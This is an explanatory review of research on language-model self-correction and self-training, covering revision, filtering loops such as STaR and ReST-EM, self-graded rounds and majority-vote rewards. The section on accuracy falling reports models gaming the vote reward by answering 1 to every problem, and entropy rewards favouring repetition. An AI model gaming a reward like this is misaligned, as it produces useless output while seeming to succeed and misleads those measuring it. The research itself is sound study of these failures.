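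A further experiment used an answer key to decide which solutions needed revision and varied only the comments. On hard mathematics problems, the untrained model's comments raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare notice that the solution seemed wrong, and the trained critic's comments added another 3.2. The untrained model could therefore comment usefully on a wrong solution, but it could not reliably tell which solutions were wrong.

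A model's own criticism could help in training, as long as an answer key graded the final result. When the model practised revising its answers with this grading as the reward, its first-try accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%. With the trained critic, it reached 31.2%.

In small models, revision can do almost as much harm as good. Qi and colleagues followed 100 answers that the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model gave to Knights and Knaves puzzles. One revision spoiled 12 of the 59 right answers and repaired 27 of the 41 wrong ones, so accuracy rose from 59% to 74%. According to the formula, accuracy would settle at 76% at those rates, so further rounds would add little. In a separate count, however, most successful repairs took three to five steps, so a constant repair rate is only a rough description. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the spoiled answers nearly cancelled out the repaired ones.

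The same paper then trained models to prefer accepted revisions over the drafts they had rejected. The smallest model stayed at 7.8%, but the 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with an answer key. As with grading, the method needs a model above some threshold of ability.

### Revising within one long answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait", and check it before finishing. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined this in eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the passages after a first candidate answer left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These passages took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The count starts at the first candidate answer, so it leaves out any errors the models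 corrected earlier.

A model can also lose a right answer by continuing to think. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model already had the right answer, and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. The model kept the right answer in all four continuations from 348 of the starting points, so a few problems caused most of the losses.

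The paper also explains why long reasoning can look more harmful than it is. Accuracy among unfinished solutions falls as the solutions get longer, mainly because the model finishes easy problems early and hard ones remain. When the same unfinished solutions continued from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose by 8.5 points for this model and by 20 points for one with 7 billion parameters. Even a perfect rule for when to stop would have added only about two points.

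The same small model recovered well from a planted mistake. At 90 of the points, the experimenters inserted a sentence that flagged an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was then right 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time when it could keep reasoning, which was almost the same as without the insertion.

Models seem much worse at escaping their own mistakes than planted ones. *Re²* (2026) had models continue failed solutions from various points, and they rarely got back to a correct path. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that 89% of reasoning errors across four models involved an early mistake that later checking built on instead of correcting. These experiments start from failures, so they contain harder problems than the planted-error test. A planted error also contradicts the reasoning before it, while a model's own early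 mistake may agree with everything that follows. Restarting the reasoning, the second paper's remedy, improved accuracy without further training.

A model's written reasoning doesn't show every error it corrects. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into solutions to grade-school problems. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family openly corrected fewer than 6% of the errors, but in 55–78% of cases they gave the right final answer even though the error remained in the text. Counting only visible corrections therefore underestimates how often models recover from errors.

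### Where revision works without an outside check

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models with no tools or answer keys. Self-correction succeeded most clearly on SAT, a logic problem in which the model must set true-or-false variables so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only means going through the clauses. They also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The last two columns show the rates $c$ and $f$, calculated from the paper's counts.

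| Task | Model | Before | After | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 6% | 50% |
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0% | 74% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 38% | 20% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 85.1% | 3% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 20.0% | 63% | 17% |

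Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its right answers to wrong ones on SAT, but it did so with more than a third of them on BBEH. Within BBEH, gains were larger on tasks that language-model judges rated as easier to verify. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is weaker evidence of self-correction than its size suggests. DeepSeek V3.1 abandoned most of its right answers there, but it had so few that choosing again could account for part of the gain. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote, so their results don't show whether revision does better than voting with the same amount of computing.

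Strong models have less to gain because their remaining errors are fewer and often harder. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models, at 94%, repaired only 16.7% of its errors, while the other two repaired 26.8% and 29.1%. By the formula, the strongest model would lose accuracy if it changed more than about 1.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Asking the models to locate the error first lowered repair rates, with the best falling from 29.1% to 12.8%.

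Yet revision now succeeds on some very difficult mathematics. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reached the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad with publicly available models. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes later systems with separate components for checking. DeepSeekMath-V2 trains a verifier and a second model that judges the verifier's work, and Aletheia, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, uses separate agents to generate, verify and revise research-level proofs. These systems show that the 2023 result was not a permanent limit on language models, but because they add structured checking, much more computing and, in some cases, trained verifiers, they don't show that simply asking a model to check its answer is enough.

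### Criticism from a tool and criticism from opinion

A survey by Chen and colleagues found that almost every new refinement system bases its criticism on an outside signal, such as a program run, a retrieved document or a logic solver, rather than on the model's opinion alone. The older pattern persists in systems that lack such a signal. One study in the survey, which tested nine models on literary translation, found that refinement mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less consistently.

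Suppose a model writes a database query for last year's sales. If it only rereads the query, it may approve a column name that doesn't exist. If it runs the query, the database returns an error, which gives the model a specific fault to fix. But if the query adds up orders instead of completed sales, it runs without an error and returns the wrong number. The model still has to rely on its own judgment to decide whether a query that runs also answers the question.

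Checking against a known correct total would reveal the mistake about orders. The model also needs to see the tool's original output, because its own summary of a failed run can reintroduce the misunderstanding that the run exposed.

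## Filtering and retraining for several rounds

An engineer can repeat filtering and fine-tuning for several rounds. In each round, the newest model answers the questions again, judges its own answers, and is fine-tuned on the ones it accepts.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly with probability $p$, and accepts a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. If fine-tuning reproduces the accepted answers perfectly, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by $a/b$:

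$$\frac{p_{\text{next}}}{1-p_{\text{next}}} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the model started with 40% accuracy on that question ($p$) and the filter kept 75% of correct answers ($a$) and a third of wrong ones ($b$), accuracy would rise to 60%, 77% and 88% over three rounds. If the two rates were reversed because the model found a particular mistake convincing, accuracy would fall to 23%, 12% and 6%. Repeated rounds therefore push accuracy on each question towards 100% or 0% when the rates stay the same.

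### STaR and ReST-EM: filtering against known answers

The best-known early versions of this loop used an answer key, which makes $b$ zero for wrong final answers. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and kept only the reasoning that led to the correct answer. Each round retrained the original GPT-J on the newest batch of reasoning. After 16 rounds the model added numbers of up to five digits with 89.5% accuracy, though it had started below 1% on two-digit sums. On GSM8K word problems, 36 rounds raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.1%.

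The loop stalls when the model stops solving new training problems, because a problem with no correct attempt adds nothing to the training data. On GSM8K, that data covered only a quarter of the problems. To get past this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer to each failed problem and asked for reasoning that leads to it. Ten more rounds with these hints brought GSM8K accuracy only to 10.7%, though hints helped more on commonsense questions.

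Filtering with an answer key also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. In STaR, sampling more varied answers made this worse, and the model's written working on arithmetic problems became nonsensical.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, scaled up the approach under the name ReST-EM. They used Google's PaLM 2 models to sample many solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, and they suggested that the models may have overfit the small set of problems. The models also improved on pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right.

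*AdaSTaR* (2025) divides these methods into those that retrain the base model each round, such as STaR and ReST-EM, and those that continue training the previous round's model. Singh and colleagues found that restarting from the base model gave similar results on the training task and much better results on related tasks than continuing did. Restarting discards earlier changes to the weights, but errors can still pass to the next round through the training data.

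### Repeated rounds with the model as grader

Song and colleagues ran the loop without an answer key on GSM8K, using Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote a short justification and then marked the answer correct or incorrect. The generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy gained by keeping only the answers marked correct, started between 1.8 and 4.1 points. It fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed in every model. On harder competition problems, the drop took about four rounds.

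Part of the first-round gain was only better formatting. The 7-billion-parameter model began at 53.2% with a gap of 4.1 points, so perfect imitation of its accepted answers should have raised it to about 57%. Both this model and the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded the scores predicted this way. The benchmark's strict scoring counts an answer only if it appears in a set phrase. Before training, a more lenient method counted more of the models' answers as correct, but after one round the two methods agreed.

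Pass@k rose over the rounds for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. The model became more likely to answer a question correctly on one try, but there were fewer questions it could answer correctly even once in many tries.

In a newer test, Qi and colleagues repeated their self-graded training of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model for three rounds on the same prompts. In one experiment, they trained the model on Knights and Knaves puzzles. In the other, they trained it on a general collection of reasoning problems and tested it on the mathematics benchmark MATH500.

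| Self-graded rounds | Puzzles, one try | Puzzles, pass@32 | MATH500, one try | MATH500, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 93.8% |
| 1 | 40.7% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 78.2% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 44.1% | 78.8% | 78.3% | 94.0% |

On the puzzles, the first round produced about three quarters of the total gain. The small third-round gain is doubtful because 44.1% was the best result from four cut-offs for accepting an answer. The other three gave 40.4% to 42.6%, below the second-round result. Generating more data within a single round also brought diminishing gains. When Qi and colleagues varied the number of self-graded pairs from 5,000 to 40,000, most of the benefit came by 20,000, and on two benchmarks the largest set gave slightly worse results.

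Unlike Song and colleagues, they saw no loss in pass@k. Dropping answers with mixed verdicts may have kept more errors out of their training data. But they also used a different model, task and training method, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

### Why the gains run out

The simplest explanation for the plateau is that training has removed the errors the model can recognise when grading, and the model accepts the remaining wrong answers about as often as the right ones. In the formula, $a/b$ has fallen to 1, so further rounds change nothing.

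The model can also lose rare correct answers. If it solves a hard question 2% of the time, there is an 85% chance that eight samples contain no correct solution. With an answer key, all eight are rejected and the question adds no training data in that round. Without one, the model may accept some of the wrong answers and train on them, which makes the correct answer even rarer. If a correct answer does appear, the model may still reject it because it looks unusual.

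Finally, the model can converge on wrong answers, as in the example where it found a mistake convincing. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly on the easy half of a question set and a 10% chance on the hard half. It accepts right answers twice as often as wrong ones on the easy half, but wrong answers twice as often as right ones on the hard half. After three rounds at these rates, accuracy is 88.9% on the easy half and 1.4% on the hard half.

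| | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (pass@1) | 30.0% | 45.1% |
| Pass@2 | 47.0% | 50.7% |
| Pass@4 | 64.1% | 52.7% |
| Pass@32 | 98.3% | 67.8% |

Average accuracy has risen by half, but with 32 tries the model now solves about two thirds of the questions instead of nearly all of them. The model grades exactly as well as it did at the start, but the gap has shrunk from 6.0 points to 2.3 because the answers to each question are now so similar that filtering has little to choose between. A shrinking gap therefore does not prove that a model's judgement has got worse.

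Song and colleagues tested this account by keeping the grader fixed while the 7-billion-parameter model went through its rounds. For large $k$, pass@k did not fall when they filtered with the correct answers, but it fell as before when they filtered with the 72-billion-parameter model. Retraining on its own text evidently wasn't enough to make the model lose questions it could solve; it lost them when there were errors in the grading. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of rejecting rare right answers from that of accepting popular wrong ones, because filtering with the correct answers prevents both.

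Diminishing returns alone don't show that the grading is at fault. Dodgson and colleagues used an outside check throughout when they trained an agent on code that freed disk space. In separate test runs of one series of models, the first retraining raised the average space gained per run from 5.2 to 18.1 gigabytes. Eleven more retrainings raised it only to 25.6, with several declines.

### Can a closed loop only sharpen?

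One general argument is that the gains from such a loop must eventually stop. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A model that trains only on its own answers and verdicts therefore gains no information about the world that it did not already have. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept this and ask why the loop helps at all.

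A model may have knowledge that does not show up in its usual output. Suppose a model begins a solution with step A 60% of the time and with step B 40% of the time. The best continuation has a probability of 30% after A and 90% after B. The most likely complete solution therefore starts with B, at 36%, compared with 18% for the best one that starts with A. A program that always takes the most likely next step will still choose A.

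Finding the most likely complete answer can be extremely hard, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. The model can therefore sample many answers, score them and learn to produce the best-scoring one directly. Sharpening, defined precisely, means training the model towards whichever answer the model itself scores highest. In tests of seven models on six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat choosing the most likely next token at each step. When Huang, Block and colleagues fine-tuned some of the models on these picks, much of the benefit carried over to ordinary use.

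The theory also gives the cost. In its basic setting, the number of samples needed grows with the average of

$$\frac{1}{\text{probability of the favoured answer}}$$

over the questions. A favoured answer that turns up once in ten samples is cheap to find, and one that turns up once in a million is out of practical reach. Some reinforcement-learning methods can do better by exploring deliberately, if the problem has enough structure to guide them. None of these guarantees concerns correctness, though. They show that a loop can reach the answer the model favours, and whether that answer is right depends on the model.

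The flat pass@32 figures for Gemma are consistent with this account, but choosing better among solutions a model can already produce is still a real gain. Someone who asks a question once cares whether the first answer is right, and a correct solution among 32 is of little use if they can't tell which one it is. Also, the solutions a model can already produce technically include ones it almost never finds. If a model solves a problem once in ten thousand tries, training that makes it succeed every other time has given it a new ability for any practical purpose.

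The information argument also doesn't limit what a model can work out. A mathematical proof adds no information to its axioms, yet finding one can take centuries. What a model learns on one problem may also help it with another. The Gemma model trained only on puzzles with two or three people, but its accuracy on those with four or five rose from 31.0% to 49.6% over three rounds. The argument is strongest for facts, since a model can't reason its way to the date of an event it has never read about. For reasoning tasks, the practical limit is the model's ability to recognise a good step when it happens to take one.

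### The self-improvement reversal

A model can also gain accuracy while losing other abilities. Wu, Li and Liu (2024) called this "self-improvement reversal" in *Progress or Regress?*. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on commonsense questions, mathematics and code. They compared filtering, training on pairs of right and wrong answers, and alternating between the two. Accuracy usually rose for four or five rounds and then levelled off or slipped. For example, filtering raised Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 41.6% to 53.9%.

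They then looked more closely at one of the models, Mistral-7B:

- **Newly solved questions.** The first-round model could solve nearly all the questions that later rounds had gained, given up to 64 tries.
- **Variety.** Over the rounds, its solutions became more alike in wording, meaning and the equations they used.
- **Harder problems.** After training on GSM8K, the model did worse on a separate algebra test with two of the three methods. Training on pairs alone raised the overall score, but the relative difference between the easiest and hardest problems widened.

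Newly solved questions are weaker evidence than they seem on the commonsense test, because each question has five options and 64 random guesses would almost always include the right one. They are stronger evidence in mathematics and code, where lucky guesses are rarer.

These loops filtered answers against a key, so wrong pseudo-labels cannot explain the decline. An outside check on final answers does not prevent a loss of variety in solutions or of performance on problems unlike those in training. Later work has narrowed this claim. A model can lose some ways of solving a question without solving fewer questions, and in the experiment by Song and colleagues, filtering with a key did not reduce pass@k. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that STaR-style training often also damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

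Wu and colleagues also suggest choosing a method based on the model's accuracy after the first round. If more than half of its sampled answers are right, training on pairs works best, either alone or alternating with filtering. Otherwise, filtering works best. This rule holds for eleven of their twelve combinations of model and dataset.

### Deciding when to stop

The evidence suggests stopping after one to three self-graded rounds and checking the model after each. For each check, an engineer can reuse the labelled sample that was used to estimate the gap before training, and record single-try accuracy, pass@k for a large $k$ such as 32, and the gap. Scoring should be lenient enough that better formatting doesn't count as progress.

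If accuracy has stopped rising, or pass@32 has dropped by more than chance would explain, the previous round's model is the one to keep. Gains in later rounds are small, so detecting them takes a fair number of questions. If a tenth of the answers change between right and wrong from one round to the next, 1,000 questions give a margin of error of about two points on the change in accuracy, which is larger than Gemma's third-round gain of 0.8 points. As with prompts and cut-offs, anyone who picks the best of several rounds needs a second labelled set to measure the chosen model's performance.

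When the gap is near zero, looking at the model's answers can show why. If the model still gives a mixture of right and wrong answers to the same question, the grader is limiting progress, and a better prompt or an outside check could make further rounds worthwhile. If nearly all its answers to a question agree, even a perfect grader has little to select from, and the engineer needs new questions or an earlier model. Gemma's answers still left plenty to select from. After its first self-graded round, two more added 3.4 points on the puzzles, while a single round graded with the answer key added 12.5.

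## Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers

In the loops described so far, the model judged each answer. An engineer can instead use a majority-vote reward, which treats the model's most frequent answer to a question as the pseudo-label and gives a reward of 1 to every sample that matches it.

Agreement can be a sign that an answer is correct, because correct solutions all end in the same answer while mistakes often scatter. Suppose a model answers a question 64 times and is right 20 times, and its 44 mistakes are spread roughly evenly over a dozen different answers. The right answer is still the most common. But if 30 of the mistakes give the same wrong answer, that answer is the most common instead.

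### Rewards based on confidence

A vote needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, while confidence rewards need only the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. In the table, $T$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave the token it wrote at position $t$. $H_t$ is the entropy at that position, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

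| Reward | Score for an answer | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\prod_t p_t$ | Likely tokens, and few of them |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t$ | Likely tokens, on average |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$ | Little uncertainty about the next token, on average |
| Self-certainty | Average divergence of the next-token probabilities from an even spread | Next-token probabilities that are far from even |

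All four assume that a model is more often right when it is confident.

### What repeated voting does to one question

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the majority-vote reward does to a single question. Let $p$ be the total probability of all solutions that end in the leading answer. If the vote stays fixed and training continues until it can gain nothing more, that probability becomes

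$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model, so a smaller $\beta$ allows a larger step. The formula multiplies the odds of the leading answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is right, and reduces the probabilities of all other answers by the same factor.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1, a wrong answer holds 40% of the probability, the right one holds 30%, and the rest is scattered.

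| | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading answer (wrong) | 40.0% | 64.4% | 83.1% | 93.1% |
| Right answer | 30.0% | 17.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |

If the right answer had started with the 40%, it would have reached 93.1% by the same arithmetic.

He and colleagues then prove that the leading answer's probability approaches 100%, and that the remaining probability eventually shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that every update raises that answer's probability. The proof uses a slightly stronger form of the second assumption, in which each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to $p'$. If every update covers the whole distance, the remaining probability is eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ at each step, or about 0.37 when $\beta$ is 1.

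They checked this on four mathematics problems, training on one at a time and taking 1,024 samples for each vote. On each problem, the same answer won throughout. Its probability started between 7% and 15% and reached between 98.5% and 99.8% by step 50.

Taking more samples makes a majority vote more consistent, which helps only if the model's most probable answer is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a different answer. If there are only two possible answers and the right one has a probability of 60%, a vote of nine samples picks the wrong one about 27% of the time, and a vote of 65 about 5% of the time. But if the right answer has a probability of 40%, the larger vote picks the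 wrong one about 95% of the time.

### The early gains are large

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which applies the majority-vote reward to the test questions themselves, without using the correct answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 answers for the vote, and GRPO trained it on 32 of them. The table gives single-try accuracy before and after training. AIME 2024 and AMC are competition problems, MATH-500 is a broader mathematics test, and GPQA has graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions.

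| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

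The method also helped DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been trained to reason, raising its score on AIME 2024 from 51.7% to 69.2%. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, but the gains on the larger mathematics sets are too large and too consistent to be chance. Gains on GPQA were small, as one would expect if its questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with the majority vote. Researchers cited by He and colleagues attribute early gains from such rewards to learning the right output format, and Wang and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models improved even with spurious rewards. But better formatting can't easily explain why the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 68.1% of the time on a single try, when a majority vote over 1,024 answers from the untrained model was right 50.8% of the time.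 He and colleagues label the test AIME 2024, but the scores match the AMC results of Zuo and colleagues.

If training had only made the model more certain of each leading answer, the model could not have beaten its initial vote. The leading answer must have changed from wrong to right on at least 17% of the questions. The theorem's first assumption therefore failed on those questions, probably because training on some questions changed the answers to others. Zuo and colleagues also found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test improved its scores on the other tests.

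In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ordinary training questions, using votes of 32 samples, and tested it on different questions. They averaged its accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. With each of three training sets, the model's peak score was about twice its score before training. With 12,000 problems from the MATH collection or 919 older AIME problems, it matched the peak of a model trained on the correct answers. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached about 75% of the final score of a model trained on the correct answers.

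### Then accuracy falls

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then dropped sharply as the voting reward jumped, while training with correct answers kept improving the model. Shafayat and colleagues found that after 1,200 steps the model wrote a few incoherent tokens and then gave the answer 1 to every problem. This earns the maximum reward because the model's answers always agree. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO, and the first model declined on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

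He and colleagues reproduced the pattern with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. At first, training with votes matched or slightly beat training with correct answers on three tests. Later, the voting reward kept rising, but test accuracy and reward accuracy fell. Reward accuracy can fall even when the vote gets no worse. In the example with the 40% wrong answer, the vote is equally wrong at every step, but reward accuracy falls from 30% to 3.5% because the model gives fewer of the scattered wrong answers that the vote correctly leaves unrewarded.

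The four confidence rewards also raised accuracy at first, but they later failed in different ways. Self-certainty declined slowly, like the majority vote. The probability reward made answers too short because it multiplies the probabilities of all tokens. Ten tokens at 90% each score 0.35, while a hundred score 0.00003. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, so they don't favor short answers, but they do reward padding. A model that repeats a phrase can predict its own next token almost perfectly, so repetition raises the reward.

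Tuning changed the timing a good deal:

- **Samples per vote.** Runs with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. This fits the point about larger votes, which favour the leading answer more consistently.
- **Updates per batch.** Splitting each batch of 64 into separate updates caused collapse within 20 steps. The model had changed by the later updates, but the rewards still came from its earlier answers.
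- **Penalty for moving away from the starting model.** With $\beta$ set to 0.005, this postponed collapse by only about 40 steps. At that value the formula multiplies the leading answer's odds by $e^{200}$, so the penalty hardly restrains it.

Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. He and colleagues conclude that collapse is a basic limit of such rewards. Their runs support this for the majority vote on a large problem set, but "inevitable" is too strong a description of their results as a whole. Training on self-certainty did not collapse at any number of samples they tested, though it did not improve the model much either. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout, while the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by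 step 40. The timing of collapse depends so much on the starting model that He and colleagues use it to gauge how promising a model is for further training.

### Training on one problem at a time

To see whether training corrects answers or only strengthens them, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems. They used the trajectory-level entropy reward and made 100 passes over each problem. In 22 of the 25 runs, training only strengthened the answer the model had preferred at the start. Two runs changed a wrong answer to a right one, and one did the reverse.

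The result depended on which sample scored highest. In the two corrected problems, the model's most common answer was wrong, but its most confident sample was usually right, so training moved the model towards that sample. In the problem the model no longer solved after training, the most confident sample switched between right and wrong.

Training on a single problem also affected other problems. In six further runs, the most confident sample was mostly wrong, so training strengthened an error. The model's answers to two problems outside the training data nevertheless changed from wrong to right. He and colleagues had picked two problems that the model had already corrected when trained on them directly, so the result shows that this transfer can happen, but not how often.

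### Why a few problems are safer than many

To test the effect of training set size, He and colleagues drew sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained on each for 600 steps of 32 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest, so repetition did not cause the collapse.

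In the most extreme case, they trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps every pseudo-label was wrong, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose. The single-problem runs had similarly strengthened an error on one problem while correcting errors on others. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's probabilities had moved about half as far from their starting values as they had with 512 problems.

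Shafayat and colleagues offer a complementary explanation. On a small set of questions, the model soon answers each one consistently, so all samples receive the same reward and training no longer changes the model. On a large set, the model keeps encountering new questions on which its votes are divided, and it can earn the reward on all of them by learning to give the same answer to every question.

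Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns this into a mathematical model. Imagine $N$ questions with two possible answers, A and B. Half the questions lean towards A and half towards B. The log-odds of answer A on question $i$, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by that of B, are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

$u_i$ affects only question $i$. $v$ affects every question, like a general habit of answering A, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly. Each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training, while every question contributes to training $v$.

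At first the contributions to the shared part cancel. Then a chance difference in the samples moves it slightly towards A. The model becomes more confident on questions that lean towards A, which increases their contributions, and less confident on those that lean towards B, which reduces theirs, so the shared part moves further towards A. This continues as long as most questions are undecided. Once a question's leading answer has more than 79% of the probability, extra confidence reduces that question's contribution, and the imbalance corrects itself.

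The outcome is therefore a race. If the questions settle on their own answers quickly, the shared habit stays small. With more questions, each one settles more slowly, and the habit has more time to grow. For votes of three samples, the number of questions at which collapse becomes likely is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(0.096/F)}, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the starting probability of each question's leading answer and $F$ is the speed at which voting strengthens it. The constant 2.6 comes from simulations. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 and $p$ at 62%, the formula gives about 500 questions, close to the 536 that Ding found by simulation. If the model starts at 73%, the threshold rises to roughly 4,500. Above 79%, this model predicts no collapse for any number of questions.

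The figure of 536 is close to the sizes at which He and colleagues saw collapse only by coincidence, because Ding chose $\lambda$ for the simulation and did not measure it in a language model. Better evidence comes from Ding's test of a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. The network had to decide whether three digits had a larger sum than three others. When Ding built it so that no shared push towards one answer was possible, it never collapsed. Adding such a push back made it collapse, and a stronger push made collapse more likely.

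Measurements of the network before training ranked runs well by risk of collapse, but they correctly predicted whether a run would collapse in only 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. The network's shared directions changed as it learned. Ding's account explains why the size of the training set matters and fits the model that answered 1 to everything, but an engineer can't yet use it to calculate a safe number of problems.

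### Keeping the answers varied

If collapse comes from losing variety, a reward for variety might prevent it. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses how strong such a reward must be. Below a lower threshold, the model always eventually commits to one answer, and above an upper threshold, it always keeps its probability spread over many answers. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

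In their simplest case, an answer's reward is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and a second term pulls all $n$ possible answers towards equal probability. The boundaries for the strength of that pull are

$$\frac{1}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{n}{4(n-1)}$$

With ten possible answers, these are 0.10 and 0.28. If the leading answer starts at 20% and the others are equal, a strength of 0.18 is enough to stop the model from committing to it. At 40%, the required strength is 0.27, so encouraging variety early takes less strength. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes samples more random, changes only how fast the model collapses.

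Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 with majority-vote rewards and added a bonus for rare answers. The bonus prevented collapse and raised pass@32, but single-try accuracy was lower than with voting alone. That trade-off is worthwhile only if an outside check can later pick the right answer from many samples. Hwang and Hwang also proved that a term that treats all answers alike doesn't change how the answers rank, so it can keep a right answer available but can't move it above a wrong one.

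To encourage variety across questions, Ding added a bonus for keeping the two possible answers balanced over the whole batch. The small Transformer no longer gave one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned another pattern that was balanced and unrelated to the task.

### Stabilising the labels

Another remedy is to keep the pseudo-labels fixed as the model changes. Shafayat and colleagues created labels by voting among Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers before training, then trained the model against those labels. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the best achieved with labels updated during training. Fixed labels remove the incentive to give every question the same answer, since that answer would match few of the labels, but they also preserve every mistake in the original vote.

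One compromise is to take labels from a slow-moving teacher, whose weights are an average of the model's recent weights, as in the mean-teacher method for images. The labels can then improve as the model does without following every short-term change. But if the model drifts steadily towards a wrong answer, the teacher eventually will too, so averaging alone can only delay the error.

Training on easier questions also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the model's samples agreed most often, which can be selected without knowing the correct answers. Accuracy did not collapse in three passes, and it reached about the level of training with correct answers on the full set. They warn that longer training could still cause collapse. In Ding's model, questions that already have confident answers resist a shared drift, which may explain the improvement.

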